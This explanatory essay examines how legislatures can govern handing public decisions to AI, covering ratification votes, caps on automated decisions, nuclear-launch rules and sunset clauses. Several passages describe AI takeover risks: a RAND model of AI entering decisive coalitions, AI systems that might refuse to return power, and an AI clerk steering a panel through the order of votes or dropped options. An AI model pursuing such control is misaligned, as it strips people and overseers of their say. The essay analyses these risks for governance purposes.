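The agency head knows the work and could approve a delegation quickly, but also has a backlog to clear. A legislature has more authority and debates in public, but its majority usually supports the government that wants the change. Huber (2017), then a judge on the constitutional court, observes in *Die Integrationsverantwortung von Bundestag und Bundesregierung* that such a majority generally has no interest in checking its own government effectively. He describes a partial remedy in which a quarter of the members of the Bundestag, Germany's lower house, can require the house to sue over an EU law that they believe intrudes on national responsibilities, even when the majority disagrees. A similar right would let the opposition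 force a vote on a delegation that the minister calls a technical adjustment.

A citizens' assembly, chosen by lot, has no government to protect. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI company or a government could give such assemblies real power in stages. At the first level, the assembly only advises. At the second, its decision takes effect unless the authority vetoes it through a procedure fixed beforehand, and at the third the authority has no veto. The fourth level is closest to a ratification requirement, because the authority commits in advance to start a binding process whenever a stated condition occurs and can no longer choose whether to put the decision to the assembly. Most experiments by AI companies are far from this. Anthropic had members of the public write principles for a model, and Ovadya and colleagues place that project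 at about the first level. They also warn against moving up too fast, since a badly informed assembly with binding power can commit everyone to a poor decision.

A referendum gives the clearest consent but suits only a few large questions. A country might hold a national vote on whether AI systems may command the police, but not on whether they may handle housing claims. Approval by a group of states makes sense when the harm or the competitive pressure crosses borders, as it does with the most capable AI models.

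The size of the majority should depend on how hard the step is to undo. The UK's *European Union Act 2011* required only a simple majority of those voting, even for steps that the government itself described as irreversible. Germany requires two thirds of both houses when a transfer changes the substance of its constitution. A supermajority requirement also makes existing bad arrangements harder to end, so it should apply only to starting a delegation. If the agency needed a two-thirds majority to automate, a simple majority should be enough to bring the caseworkers back.

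### On whose evidence

Under the British Act, the minister who had negotiated a treaty change also gave the first opinion on whether it transferred power. But the minister had to publish reasons, which any member of the public could challenge in court.

An agency that wants to automate has a similar interest in a favourable account, and its supplier has a stronger one. The legislature could ask an auditor who depends on neither to have people decide a random sample of claims again without seeing the system's answers. Suppose the system has the fault from the earlier example, which wrongly refuses 20 of 9,800 claims. The probability that a sample of n claims contains none of these errors is

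(1 − 20/9,800)ⁿ

This falls below 5% when n reaches about 1,470. At the old pace of 25 claims a day each, four caseworkers could decide that many in three weeks. That is little work compared with the stakes, but rarer faults require far larger samples, and the agency can run the test only while it still employs people who can decide a claim from scratch.

### What happens without approval

The Lisbon Treaty contains a "bridging clause", which allows national leaders to replace unanimous voting with majority voting in a whole policy area. The leaders must all agree, and the change can then go ahead unless a national parliament objects within six months. The German court ruled that this right to object is no substitute for ratification. Halberstam and Mollers (2009), who criticise the judgment, quote its view that silence from the two houses is "not sufficient" to exercise their responsibility.

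The resulting German law reverses the treaty's default, under which inaction by the Bundestag would have let the change through. According to the Bundestag's *Vetorecht der nationalen Parlamente bei Brückenklauseln* (2018), a research note for a member of parliament, Germany's representative may agree to use the general clause only after a German statute on the question is in force, and must otherwise vote no. The law also forbids abstention, which would not block a unanimous EU decision. Inaction by the Bundestag therefore stops the change for the whole EU.

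For the benefits agency, one possible set of rules would look like this:

| Step | Who approves | Majority | If nobody votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts and caseworkers sign | Agency head, with published reasons | None | Caseworkers write their own decisions |
| AI decides 6,000 simple claims a day | Legislature | Simple | Caseworkers keep signing |
| Agency widens the definition of a simple claim | Legislature, on the total since its last vote | Simple | The old definition stands |
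| Staff numbers fall too low to take the work back | Legislature | Two thirds | The agency keeps hiring |

The second row should also apply once caseworkers sign nearly every draft unchanged. Enforcing the requirement by voiding every unapproved decision would make claimants repay money because of the agency's mistake. It would be fairer to let payments stand and send every unapproved refusal to a caseworker.

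### How the European rules fared

The strictest part of the German rule has had almost no occasion to apply. By 2023 the EU had never used the general bridging clause. The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, attributes this to the unanimity requirement. Because any member government can block the clause's use, nobody can tell how much the German rule contributed.

The wider principle was more useful during the euro crisis. The Bundestag had to approve each large rescue measure separately, and could not give a general authorisation for Germany's share of the permanent rescue fund, about €190 billion. Huber notes that some people found this control burdensome. When governments amended the treaty to give the fund a legal basis, the German government planned to use an ordinary statute, but later accepted that it needed a two-thirds majority in both houses. It won those majorities,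 as it always had when new countries joined the EU. Huber judges the overall record mixed. Parliament did take explicit decisions, but it approved the big measures, so the evidence for the rule is mostly the conditions and continuing control that parliament obtained.

Britain never held a referendum under its Act. The 2016 vote on leaving the EU rested on a separate law. The government had designed the Act's referendum requirement to matter only if ministers supported a transfer, because otherwise they would refuse it during the negotiations. The lack of referendums could therefore mean that the Act deterred ministers from agreeing to anything that would need one. Yowell (2012), in *EU Act 2011*, speculated about whether the Act had influenced Prime Minister David Cameron's veto of proposed treaty changes in December 2011, but this is weak evidence of deterrence because it is a single case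 and the veto had several possible motives.

Parliament passed at least seven statutes to meet the Act's lesser requirement, approval by statute, and several concerned very small matters. In 2013 it approved a decision about the number of European commissioners. Four years later, the *European Union (Approvals) Act 2017* let Albania and Serbia take part in the work of an EU human rights agency, as observers according to the UK government's *EU (Approvals) Bill* factsheet. These decisions needed a full statute because of the treaty article they were based on, regardless of their importance. A rule for AI that depended on a formal feature, such as the purchase of any software containing a language model, would also fill the legislature's time with trivia and teach its members to approve without reading.

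The UK Parliament repealed the lock with effect from 4 July 2018. That April, Prospect's *Why a second Brexit referendum is required by law* (2018) had argued that the Act entitled voters to a referendum on the terms of Britain's departure, but a bill to repeal the Act was already before Parliament. The repeal sat in a clause on "consequential changes", and the House of Commons never debated it, according to *Always read the small print* by Andrew Adonis, a member of the House of Lords who wanted such a referendum. The repeal was not necessarily an evasion, since a country that was leaving the EU had little further use for the Act. But a legislature can remove an ordinary statute as easily as it passed it, and few people may notice. Germany's rule is harder to remove because the court derived it from the constitution.

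### When approval comes afterwards

Two American rules let the executive act first and gave Congress a way to stop it later. The War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over President Nixon's veto in 1973, requires a president who sends forces into hostilities to report within 48 hours. The president must withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves the operation, with up to 30 more days for a safe withdrawal. As written, this default is as strict as the German one, because the operation must end if Congress does nothing.

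In practice, presidents have controlled whether the clock starts. It runs from a particular type of report, and of the more than one hundred reports that presidents sent in the law's first four decades, only one cited the relevant provision. That report concerned the 1975 rescue of the crew of the *Mayaguez*, an American merchant ship, and the operation was over when Congress received it. In 2011 the Obama administration continued air strikes on Libya beyond 60 days, arguing that such limited operations did not amount to "hostilities". Courts have not enforced the limit either. When members of Congress sued over the 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, which lasted 78 days, a federal appeals court held that they had no standing. Timing also works against Congress, because after 60 days a vote to refuse looks like abandoning troops in the field. Legislators would be in a similar position if an agency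 had already let its caseworkers go.

The second rule was the legislative veto, which let Congress give the executive a power and then cancel particular uses of it by a vote of one or both houses, without the president's signature. Jagdish Rai Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, won a suspension of deportation under one such law, and the House of Representatives cancelled it in 1975. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure in both houses and presenting it to the president. Justice Byron White, dissenting, counted nearly 200 statutory provisions with similar vetoes.

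The court struck down Congress's veto but left in place the executive power that Congress had handed over on the understanding that it could object. To stop a president, Congress must now usually pass a law and, if the president vetoes it, override the veto with a two-thirds vote in both houses. Thirty-four senators can therefore preserve a power that a majority of Congress wants to take back. In 2019 both houses voted to end the national emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but Trump vetoed the measure and the House failed to override him.

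Under *Chadha*, Congress can still withhold a power until it passes a statute. A ratification requirement for AI in the United States could work this way, but one that relied on approval by a single congressional committee would probably be invalid. The case also gives drafters in other countries a reason to specify that if a court strikes down the approval requirement, the authority to delegate ends too.

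### Proposals made for AI

*Idea*, a short post by the philosopher William MacAskill (2026), outlines the most developed proposal for a single large decision point, an "intelligence explosion convention". MacAskill presents it as work in progress and does not currently plan to develop it further. The proposal would work in three steps.

First, a panel of leading experts decides when an intelligence explosion has begun. The panel consults technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators but is not bound by them. The decision should come before AI systems can seriously threaten to take over and before any country is far more powerful than the rest, but late enough that politicians can see what is coming and AI can help them deliberate.

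Second, the United States pauses frontier AI development for one month, as it committed in advance to do. Third, it holds a convention during that month. Other countries may send delegates if they verifiably pause too and refrain from aggressive acts such as stealing models. The delegates draft treaties on questions that have little or no regulation, including limits on further AI development, ownership of resources in space, the rights of digital beings, and the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. MacAskill expects the United States would still make the final decisions, much as it largely wrote the United Nations Charter.

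The main argument for the plan is that it turns a gradual process into a visible step that politicians and the public can organise around. It also places the pause when extra time is most useful. A one-month delay would do little to weaken the leading country's position if its lead is longer than a month, which MacAskill thinks is likely. AI researchers could press a hesitant government by agreeing beforehand to stop work unless it kept its promise.

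MacAskill lists several weaknesses in the proposal. The leading country may prefer to race ahead and take everything. Rivals would have a month to steal its models. If AI improves within days, the convention would meet too late, and if it improves over many years, ordinary politics may be enough. MacAskill thinks the strongest alternative is to regulate each issue now, but that people will know more and have more help from AI if they decide nearer the time.

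A reader's objection is that everyone might wait for an explosion that never comes and neglect the dangers that accumulate meanwhile. This seems more serious for gradual delegation. The benefits agency could pass through all its stages without a response from a panel watching for explosive progress.

Unlike a ratification requirement, the convention also lets development resume by default if the month ends without a treaty, unless the participants agree to extend the pause. A government that wants no rules therefore only has to keep talking until the month ends. Making the pause last until the delegates approve something would remove this incentive to stall, but the plan is acceptable to the leading country because the pause is short and fixed.

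Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, choose the opposite default. They propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would halt dangerous advances in AI until development can proceed without catastrophic risk, while preserving access to current, safe applications. Much of the proposal concerns verification because the two sides do not trust each other. The halt would continue without a further vote, which puts the burden on those who want to resume.

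The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, has the same default. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably". By the time the Center for AI Safety described the statement in its newsletter, more than 50,000 people had signed it, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right.

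Requiring both conditions has an advantage, because scientists judge safety, which voters have little basis for assessing, while the public decides whether to consent, on which scientists have no special authority. Either group can keep the ban in place. But the statement doesn't specify who decides whether a condition has been met, by what majority, or through what procedure. "Broad" consensus could mean 70% of researchers or 95%, and the relevant public could be one country or the whole world. A company that wanted to proceed could commission a favourable survey, and its opponents could always find dissenting scientists. thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in the organisers' own poll, 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. That poll measured support for the ban, and someone would still have to decide what result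 would lift it. A law would have to settle these details, which are too much for a statement of a few dozen words.

All of these proposals concern the most capable systems, and most address how those systems are developed. They would not cover an ordinary AI system that gradually takes over a public office.

### How approval becomes a formality

An institution can avoid a vote by dividing a transfer into pieces. The agency went from 6,000 automated claims a day to 9,800 in five steps, an average of 760 each. If the law required approval only for increases above 1,000, none of these steps would need it. Presidents have used a similar method to avoid the limits in the War Powers Resolution. During clashes with Iran in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, the Reagan administration reported each incident separately, so that no sixty-day period ran.

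Laws in other areas already forbid this trick. EU procurement rules bar public bodies from splitting a contract to stay below the value at which they must invite competing bids. American law makes it a crime to break up cash transactions to avoid the report that banks file above $10,000. Enforcing either rule requires proving that the purpose was evasion, which is difficult when each step had a sensible reason of its own. Counting everything since the last approval removes the need to prove intent. The agency's second widening would bring the total to about 1,520 and trigger a vote, whatever its managers intended. This fails only if the transfer is spread across several agencies, each with a separate count, so someone has to add up the counts across the government.

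Approval also loses its meaning if the approvers rely on the AI system's account of itself, even if the system has no influence over which options reach them. Even experts find it hard to set aside a recommendation they have already seen. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists a set of mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the ratings were deliberately wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. A legislator reading a summary of an audit knows far less about its subject than these radiologists knew about mammograms.

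Finally, people may sign without reviewing. One possible reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated aid indicates instead of checking for oneself. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students performed simulated flight tasks, and some of the students had an aid that was usually reliable. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who watched the same instruments without an aid.

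From 2014, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could change the result, but AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation, reported in 2019 that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Some lacked time, and others feared having to justify themselves to a supervisor. The low rate alone does not show that they were careless. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme, partly because a ministerial regulation rather than a statute determined which personal data it used. The government later abandoned it. The requirement of parliamentary approval thus helped to end a scheme whose individual results clerks had rarely changed.

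Not every study finds automation bias. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. The comparison cannot show whether they trusted both too much, but it suggests that rubber-stamping is not limited to AI advice, as when a minister signs whatever the department prepares.

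Procedure can reduce over-reliance on AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI recommendation, for instance by having them decide first. Participants over-relied on the AI less than when they were only shown explanations, but they liked the most effective designs least. An agency under pressure to clear a backlog would probably drop such a design unless the terms of its approval required it.

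*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies that rely on human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require of them. Green therefore proposes a ratification requirement. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve the justification. Under this requirement, the benefits agency would have had to test its caseworkers before they received the first draft. If they had caught only a few of the wrong drafts planted in the test, the legislature would have known that it was voting on automated decisions, even though a person would sign each one.

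## How can a legal cap limit what AI decides?

A delegation cap lets an agency delegate decisions to AI freely up to a fixed limit, after which it must ask for more. A ratification requirement instead has a legislature judge each proposed step. If nobody acts, the cap stays where it is. The closest existing examples are laws and policies that reserve certain decisions for people, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon or refuse to pay for medical care.

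### Share, scope, stake and speed

A cap on share limits the fraction of decisions that an AI system may settle. If the benefits agency may automate at most 60% of its 10,000 daily claims, it has to employ enough caseworkers to decide the other 4,000. But the agency could weaken the cap by changing what it counts as a decision. If it also counted changes of address and gave 5,000 of them a day to its caseworkers, the total would rise to 15,000, and the AI system could settle 9,000 of the 10,000 claims without exceeding 60%. EU law sets a similar rule for streaming services, requiring European works to make up at least 30% of their catalogues. The European Commission's guidelines count titles instead of hours or views, so a film that nobody watches counts as much as a popular one. A share cap for AI would have to define what counts as one decision, and whether an AI draft that a person merely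 signs counts as the person's decision.

A cap on scope reserves certain kinds of decision for people. For example, a legislature could let the AI system approve claims but leave every refusal to a caseworker. Scope caps are easy to explain, and a sharp line makes them easy to check, as with the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory. But an agency can evade such a cap by renaming what it does. If only people may refuse a claim, the AI system can close it as incomplete, and the claimant still gets no money. The law should therefore define a refusal by what happens to the claimant.

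A legal cap on the stakes of the decisions AI can make keeps the largest ones with people. Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* proposes such a cap for the United States. Congress would define "life-altering decisions" and require an identifiable person to review each one and document the reasons for approving or rejecting it. The paper's main example, COMPAS, shows how hard this is to do well. Some American courts use this program, which forecasts whether a defendant will reoffend, in sentencing and parole decisions. An identifiable judge already signs each of those sentences. Requiring written reasons would add something, but a judge could take them from the program's report. Agencies can also avoid a cap by dividing a large decision. Under a €5,000 limit, they could split an annual award of €9,600 into two six-month awards of €4,800. A cap on individual decisions also ignores their combined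 effect, and a thousand small refusals may do more harm than one large one.

A cap on speed limits how fast delegation may grow. If the automated share could rise by only five percentage points a year, the benefits agency would need almost twenty years to reach 98%. That leaves time to notice faults and change course, but it sets no final limit. An agency could also evade the cap by closing one benefit and opening another that is automated from its first day. A 2019 California law on rent has a similar loophole. It bars most landlords it covers from raising a sitting tenant's rent by more than 10% a year, but they can charge the next tenant whatever they like. The same law restricts evictions, partly to stop landlords from replacing tenants to raise the rent. A speed cap for AI could treat a replacement programme as a continuation of the old one.

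Each cap leaves a different gap, so a legislature would do better to combine caps than to rely on one. It might bar the AI system from refusing any claim and let it settle a share of claims that rises slowly to a maximum of 60%.

A cap is only useful if the deciding body can still refuse to raise it when the agency reaches it. Congress has raised, extended or redefined the US debt limit, a fixed ceiling on federal borrowing, about eighty times since 1960. By the time the government approaches the ceiling, Congress has already passed the spending and tax laws that make more borrowing necessary. The limit does force an explicit vote, but by then refusing would risk a default. The benefits agency could create the same situation by letting caseworkers go because it expects a higher cap. It should have to request an increase early, perhaps when it reaches 50%, and keep its staff until it has an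 answer.

### Counting the groups that can decide

All four caps count decisions, whereas *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for RAND by Moon and Boudreaux (2026), counts the groups able to make them. It builds on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach joint decisions. A decisive coalition is a group whose members can settle an outcome by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would end that power.

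Imagine a panel of nine that hears appeals against the benefits agency's refusals and decides by majority. Any five members who agree can settle an appeal. A group of six can too, but it has one member more than it needs. The number of minimal coalitions is the number of ways to choose five members from nine:

9! / (5! · 4!) = 126

At first people hold all nine seats. The government then gives seats to AI systems, one at a time.

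| AI seats | Human seats | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Minimal coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 126 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 56 | 70 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 21 | 105 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 120 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 125 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 125 | 1 |

With four AI seats, every coalition includes a person, and the five people can still decide alone if they all agree. With a fifth AI seat, the AI systems can decide alone and the people no longer can. A cap of four seats would therefore keep the final say with people, at least formally. The average number of people in a minimal coalition falls only from 2.8 to 2.2 when the fifth seat is added, so the average understates how much that seat matters. The table also shows that the first AI seat removes 70 of the 126 ways in which five people could settle an appeal among themselves.

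Even four seats may be too many if the same model fills all of them. Suppose the four copies always vote together. They need only one person to join them, whereas the people must be unanimous to defeat them. If each person independently agrees with the copies half the time, the copies get their way with probability

1 − (½)⁵ = 31/32

or about 97%. A law that caps AI seats should therefore also limit how many of them one model, or close relatives of it, may hold.

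The cap also has to fit the voting rule. If the panel needed six votes to overturn a refusal, the five people could not do it alone. Four AI systems could then block every appeal by voting against it, even though they could not grant one on their own.

### Three measures and three routes

Moon and Boudreaux propose three measures of how decision-making power is shifting: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition. On the nine-seat panel, these measures would show which groups can settle an appeal, how many members such a group needs, and how many of those members are people.

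They also describe three routes by which AI can erode human agency, people's capacity to shape what happens to them collectively. In the first, human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part. If the government cut the panel from nine people to three and let software do the rest of the work, two people could settle an appeal and only three minimal coalitions would remain, though no AI system would hold a seat. In the second, AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain power to decide and enter the decisive groups, as in the table. In the third, agenda control, AI systems shape the options that reach the people who decide.

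In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, and nobody outside it has any influence. If the coalition has only one member, social choice theorists call that member a dictator, a term that *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016) also applies to combining conflicting beliefs. An AI model that held five of the nine seats and always voted them as a block would be a dictator on the panel, even though four people would still vote.

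In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to take power back from AI. The AI systems in control would have to agree to return it, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be costly and complicated.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes domains, such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. Their summary gives no number, because the minimum should depend on what makes each domain's decisions legitimate and reversible. They also want researchers to test whether an AI system removes people from decisive coalitions or shapes their options, and organisations to track how the composition of those coalitions changes over time. The US National Institute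 of Standards and Technology could add such changes to the AI risks it helps organisations measure. Boudreaux says the two are developing "agency audits" for this purpose. The audits could also use warning signs such as how often people override AI recommendations.

A legislature would need to define "human presence" more precisely before enacting it. The term could mean that AI systems can never decide without a person, or that people can always decide without AI. On a nine-seat panel that decides by simple majority, a cap of four AI seats achieves both. If decisions need six votes, AI systems cannot decide alone until they hold six seats, but people can decide alone only if AI systems hold no more than three. If the law required only that each winning coalition include one person, an agency could comply by finding one agreeable person.

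The model is also easier to apply to a panel than to an office. Each caseworker at the benefits agency can formally settle a claim alone, so a person decides every claim. But once the caseworkers sign nearly every draft unchanged, someone has to judge whether to count them as human decision-makers or as part of the AI system's coalition. That judgment requires evidence about what the caseworkers do when a draft is wrong, which the formula doesn't provide.

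### Who drafts the options

A cap on seats does not limit AI's control over the agenda. The earlier panel of nine people and no AI members might have an AI clerk that reads each file and drafts the options. All 126 minimal coalitions would still consist entirely of people, so the panel would satisfy even a cap of zero. But if the clerk presents only refusal and half payment, the panel will not consider paying in full unless a member thinks of it.

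The clerk may not even have to leave anything out. Social choice theorists have long known that whoever sets the order of votes can sometimes choose the winner. Suppose the panel has three groups of three members:

- The first group prefers full payment, then half payment, then refusal.
- The second prefers half payment, then refusal, then full payment.
- The third dislikes compromises, and prefers refusal, then full payment, then half payment.

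The panel prefers full payment to half payment, half payment to refusal, and refusal to full payment, each by six votes to three. If it first votes between full and half payment, full payment wins and then loses to refusal. If it first votes between half payment and refusal, half payment wins and then loses to full payment. So even when all nine members vote honestly, the order of votes set by the clerk determines whether they refuse the claim or pay it in full.

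Preferences do not often form such a circle, and experienced members might notice the trick. Leaving an option out is simpler and works whatever the members prefer. It can also happen without bad intent, because an AI clerk trained on past decisions may drop options the panel has rarely chosen.

To limit this kind of influence, a cap would have to cover the drafting too. People could prepare a random tenth of the appeals from the original file, without seeing the AI system's version, and an auditor could compare the two sets of options. Members could also have the right to add an option and to change the order of votes. That right helps only members who know the case well enough to use it, and learning a case that well takes much of the time the clerk was supposed to save.

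### Nuclear weapons

Governments have come closest to agreeing a cap on AI for the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the leaders of the United States and China agreed that people, not AI, should make that decision, as RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) recounts. The next month the principle entered US law through U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the yearly defence policy act. The section declares a US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, but it creates no procedure for enforcing that policy.

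In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the next defence policy act with a stricter rule, which would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Congress had not passed the act when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) appeared on 17 November.

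Nuclear-armed states accept the principle of human control more readily than an outside rule requiring it. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution that demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. The committee vote on the draft was 118 for and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among the nine, and RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained. The resolution does not bind states. The American vote fits poorly with American policy, and probably reflects resistance to international regulation more than any wish to let a machine decide.

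All these rules protect the last step, the decision to launch. A president might have only minutes to respond to a reported attack, and would rely on what the warning system detected and the responses staff had prepared. An AI system that identified the attack and ranked the responses would therefore have agenda control over the president's decision, and a ban on AI launch decisions would not prevent this. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former US officials discuss how AI is starting to enter command and early-warning systems. Progress seems slow so far. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp put nuclear operations well behind the Pentagon's other uses of AI, such as intelligence analysis and planning.

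Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of June 2026 would apply at an earlier stage, banning the use of AI in nuclear targeting. The committee left that ban out. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. One such safeguard might require officers to confirm an AI-generated warning against the original sensor data before it reaches the president.

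For other weapons, the American limit is looser and easier to change. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but has never clearly defined them. The Senate draft would add details, including a way for operators to intervene or stop a system. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators in May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating" and that such policies would change more often than before. At the time, the department was asking to raise its autonomous warfare group's budget from $225 million to $55 billion in a year. A department that writes its own cap can loosen it when it becomes inconvenient, which is one reason for Congress to put the limit in a statute. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would write several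 existing Pentagon policies into law, including the one on nuclear decisions, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*.

### Refusals of medical care

Several US states limit what AI may decide in health insurance. A California law in force since January 2025 bars insurers' AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that judgement. Texas followed in September 2025 with a law that bars automated systems from making such a refusal, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent judgement.

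Under these caps, an insurer can generally still let software approve a treatment at once, but a person must make any denial. This design makes sense when one kind of error does much more harm than the other, and it keeps the cost of the rule down because most requests are approved. The benefits agency could use the same design.

Even when a doctor must sign off on a decision, the doctor may barely review it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, with the help of a program that flagged mismatches between tests and diagnoses. Cigna disputed the account and said the program was simple sorting software, not AI. Either way, many states already required a doctor's review at the time, so a rule that only specifies who must decide would have changed nothing.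 Arizona requires independent judgement to address this problem, but to enforce that requirement, a regulator would need records of how long reviewers spent and what they read.

State laws also leave out many patients. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, and these plans cover most Americans who get insurance through work. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, which makes it even less certain how long such caps will last.

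### Solely automated decisions in Europe

Europe has the oldest general cap. A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on an automated profile, and the EU later adopted a broader rule in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The cap therefore depends on both scope and stakes. It does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. If a company relies on contract or consent, the person can contest the result and demand that a human step in.

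The word "solely" could let a company avoid the cap by adding a person who signs. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated a score, and a bank then refused a loan. The agency argued that the bank had made the decision, but the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This is the clearest case of a legal cap that covers a system with real authority over a decision, even when that system only prepares the choice. The ruling also goes some way towards limiting agenda control, but it concerns a score that largely determines one person's outcome, so it would be harder to apply to a system that only chose which options a committee discussed.

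Lawmakers have since moved to loosen the cap. Britain kept the European rule after leaving the EU, but a 2025 act allows most solely automated decisions as long as people can contest them and obtain human intervention, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The act counts a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", so having someone sign off without reviewing the decision is not enough. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that companies could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. The change needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. The British reform went through an open legislative process and the European proposal entered one, so the cap did lead lawmakers to consider explicitly how much to delegate, even if they chose to delegate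 more.

One rule in the EU's AI Act also comes close to the minimum that Moon and Boudreaux recommend, because it sets a number. Nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, which recognises people at a distance by features such as their faces, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone it along with other duties for high-risk systems. EU or national law can waive it for policing and border control, where many of these systems operate. Two separate checks make a careless confirmation less likely, but both people start from the match that the system selected.

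## Do sunset clauses make anyone reconsider?

A cap stays in place until somebody asks to raise it, so nobody has to review the delegation it permits. If a legislature lets the benefits agency automate 6,000 claims a day, the agency could do so for thirty years, with one AI system after another, without justifying it again. A sunset clause gives the authority an end date, so keeping it takes a new decision. Legislatures have long used such clauses for government agencies, emergency powers and surveillance, but that experience applies to AI only by analogy.

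### Who has to win the vote

An ordinary law stays in force until its opponents assemble a majority to repeal it, whereas a law with a sunset clause lapses unless its supporters assemble a majority to renew it. The difference is largest where several bodies must agree on any new law. Suppose two houses and a president must all consent, and each independently has an even chance of agreeing. Any bill then passes with probability (½)³, or one in eight, so a permanent authority survives a repeal attempt seven times in eight, while an expiring one is renewed one time in eight.

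Many legislators prefer to keep what already exists, and they may expect more blame for a harmful lapse than for a renewal that few people notice. A sunset clause therefore puts pressure on the authority's supporters only if they believe the authority might end.

Laws with sunset clauses do sometimes expire. The American ban on certain assault weapons ended in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it. Several surveillance powers created in the years after the September 2001 attacks lapsed in March 2020, when the House of Representatives left without voting on an extension. In other cases, nobody is willing to let the deadline pass. In 2009 the Texas legislature went home without renewing several agencies, including the Department of Transportation, and the governor had to call a special session to renew them.

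A sunset clause can also help a doubtful proposal pass. In 2001 Congress gave a large package of tax cuts an expiry date, partly because permanent cuts would have needed 60 votes in the Senate under its budget rules. It later extended the cuts and made most of them permanent. Similarly, a minister might win approval for a three-year trial of automated decisions that no legislature would have accepted as permanent, and by the third year the caseworkers who used to make those decisions could be gone.

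### Texas

Texas has one of the most elaborate systems. Since 1977, most state agencies there have had a date on which they cease to exist unless the legislature passes a bill to continue them, typically for 12 years. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) describes the steps. The commission has ten legislators and two members of the public. The agency first evaluates itself. The commission's staff then examine the agency, starting with whether the state still needs it, take comments in confidence and publish a report. The commission holds a public hearing and votes on its recommendations at a second meeting. The legislature then considers a bill for that agency. If no bill passes, the agency has up to a year to close.

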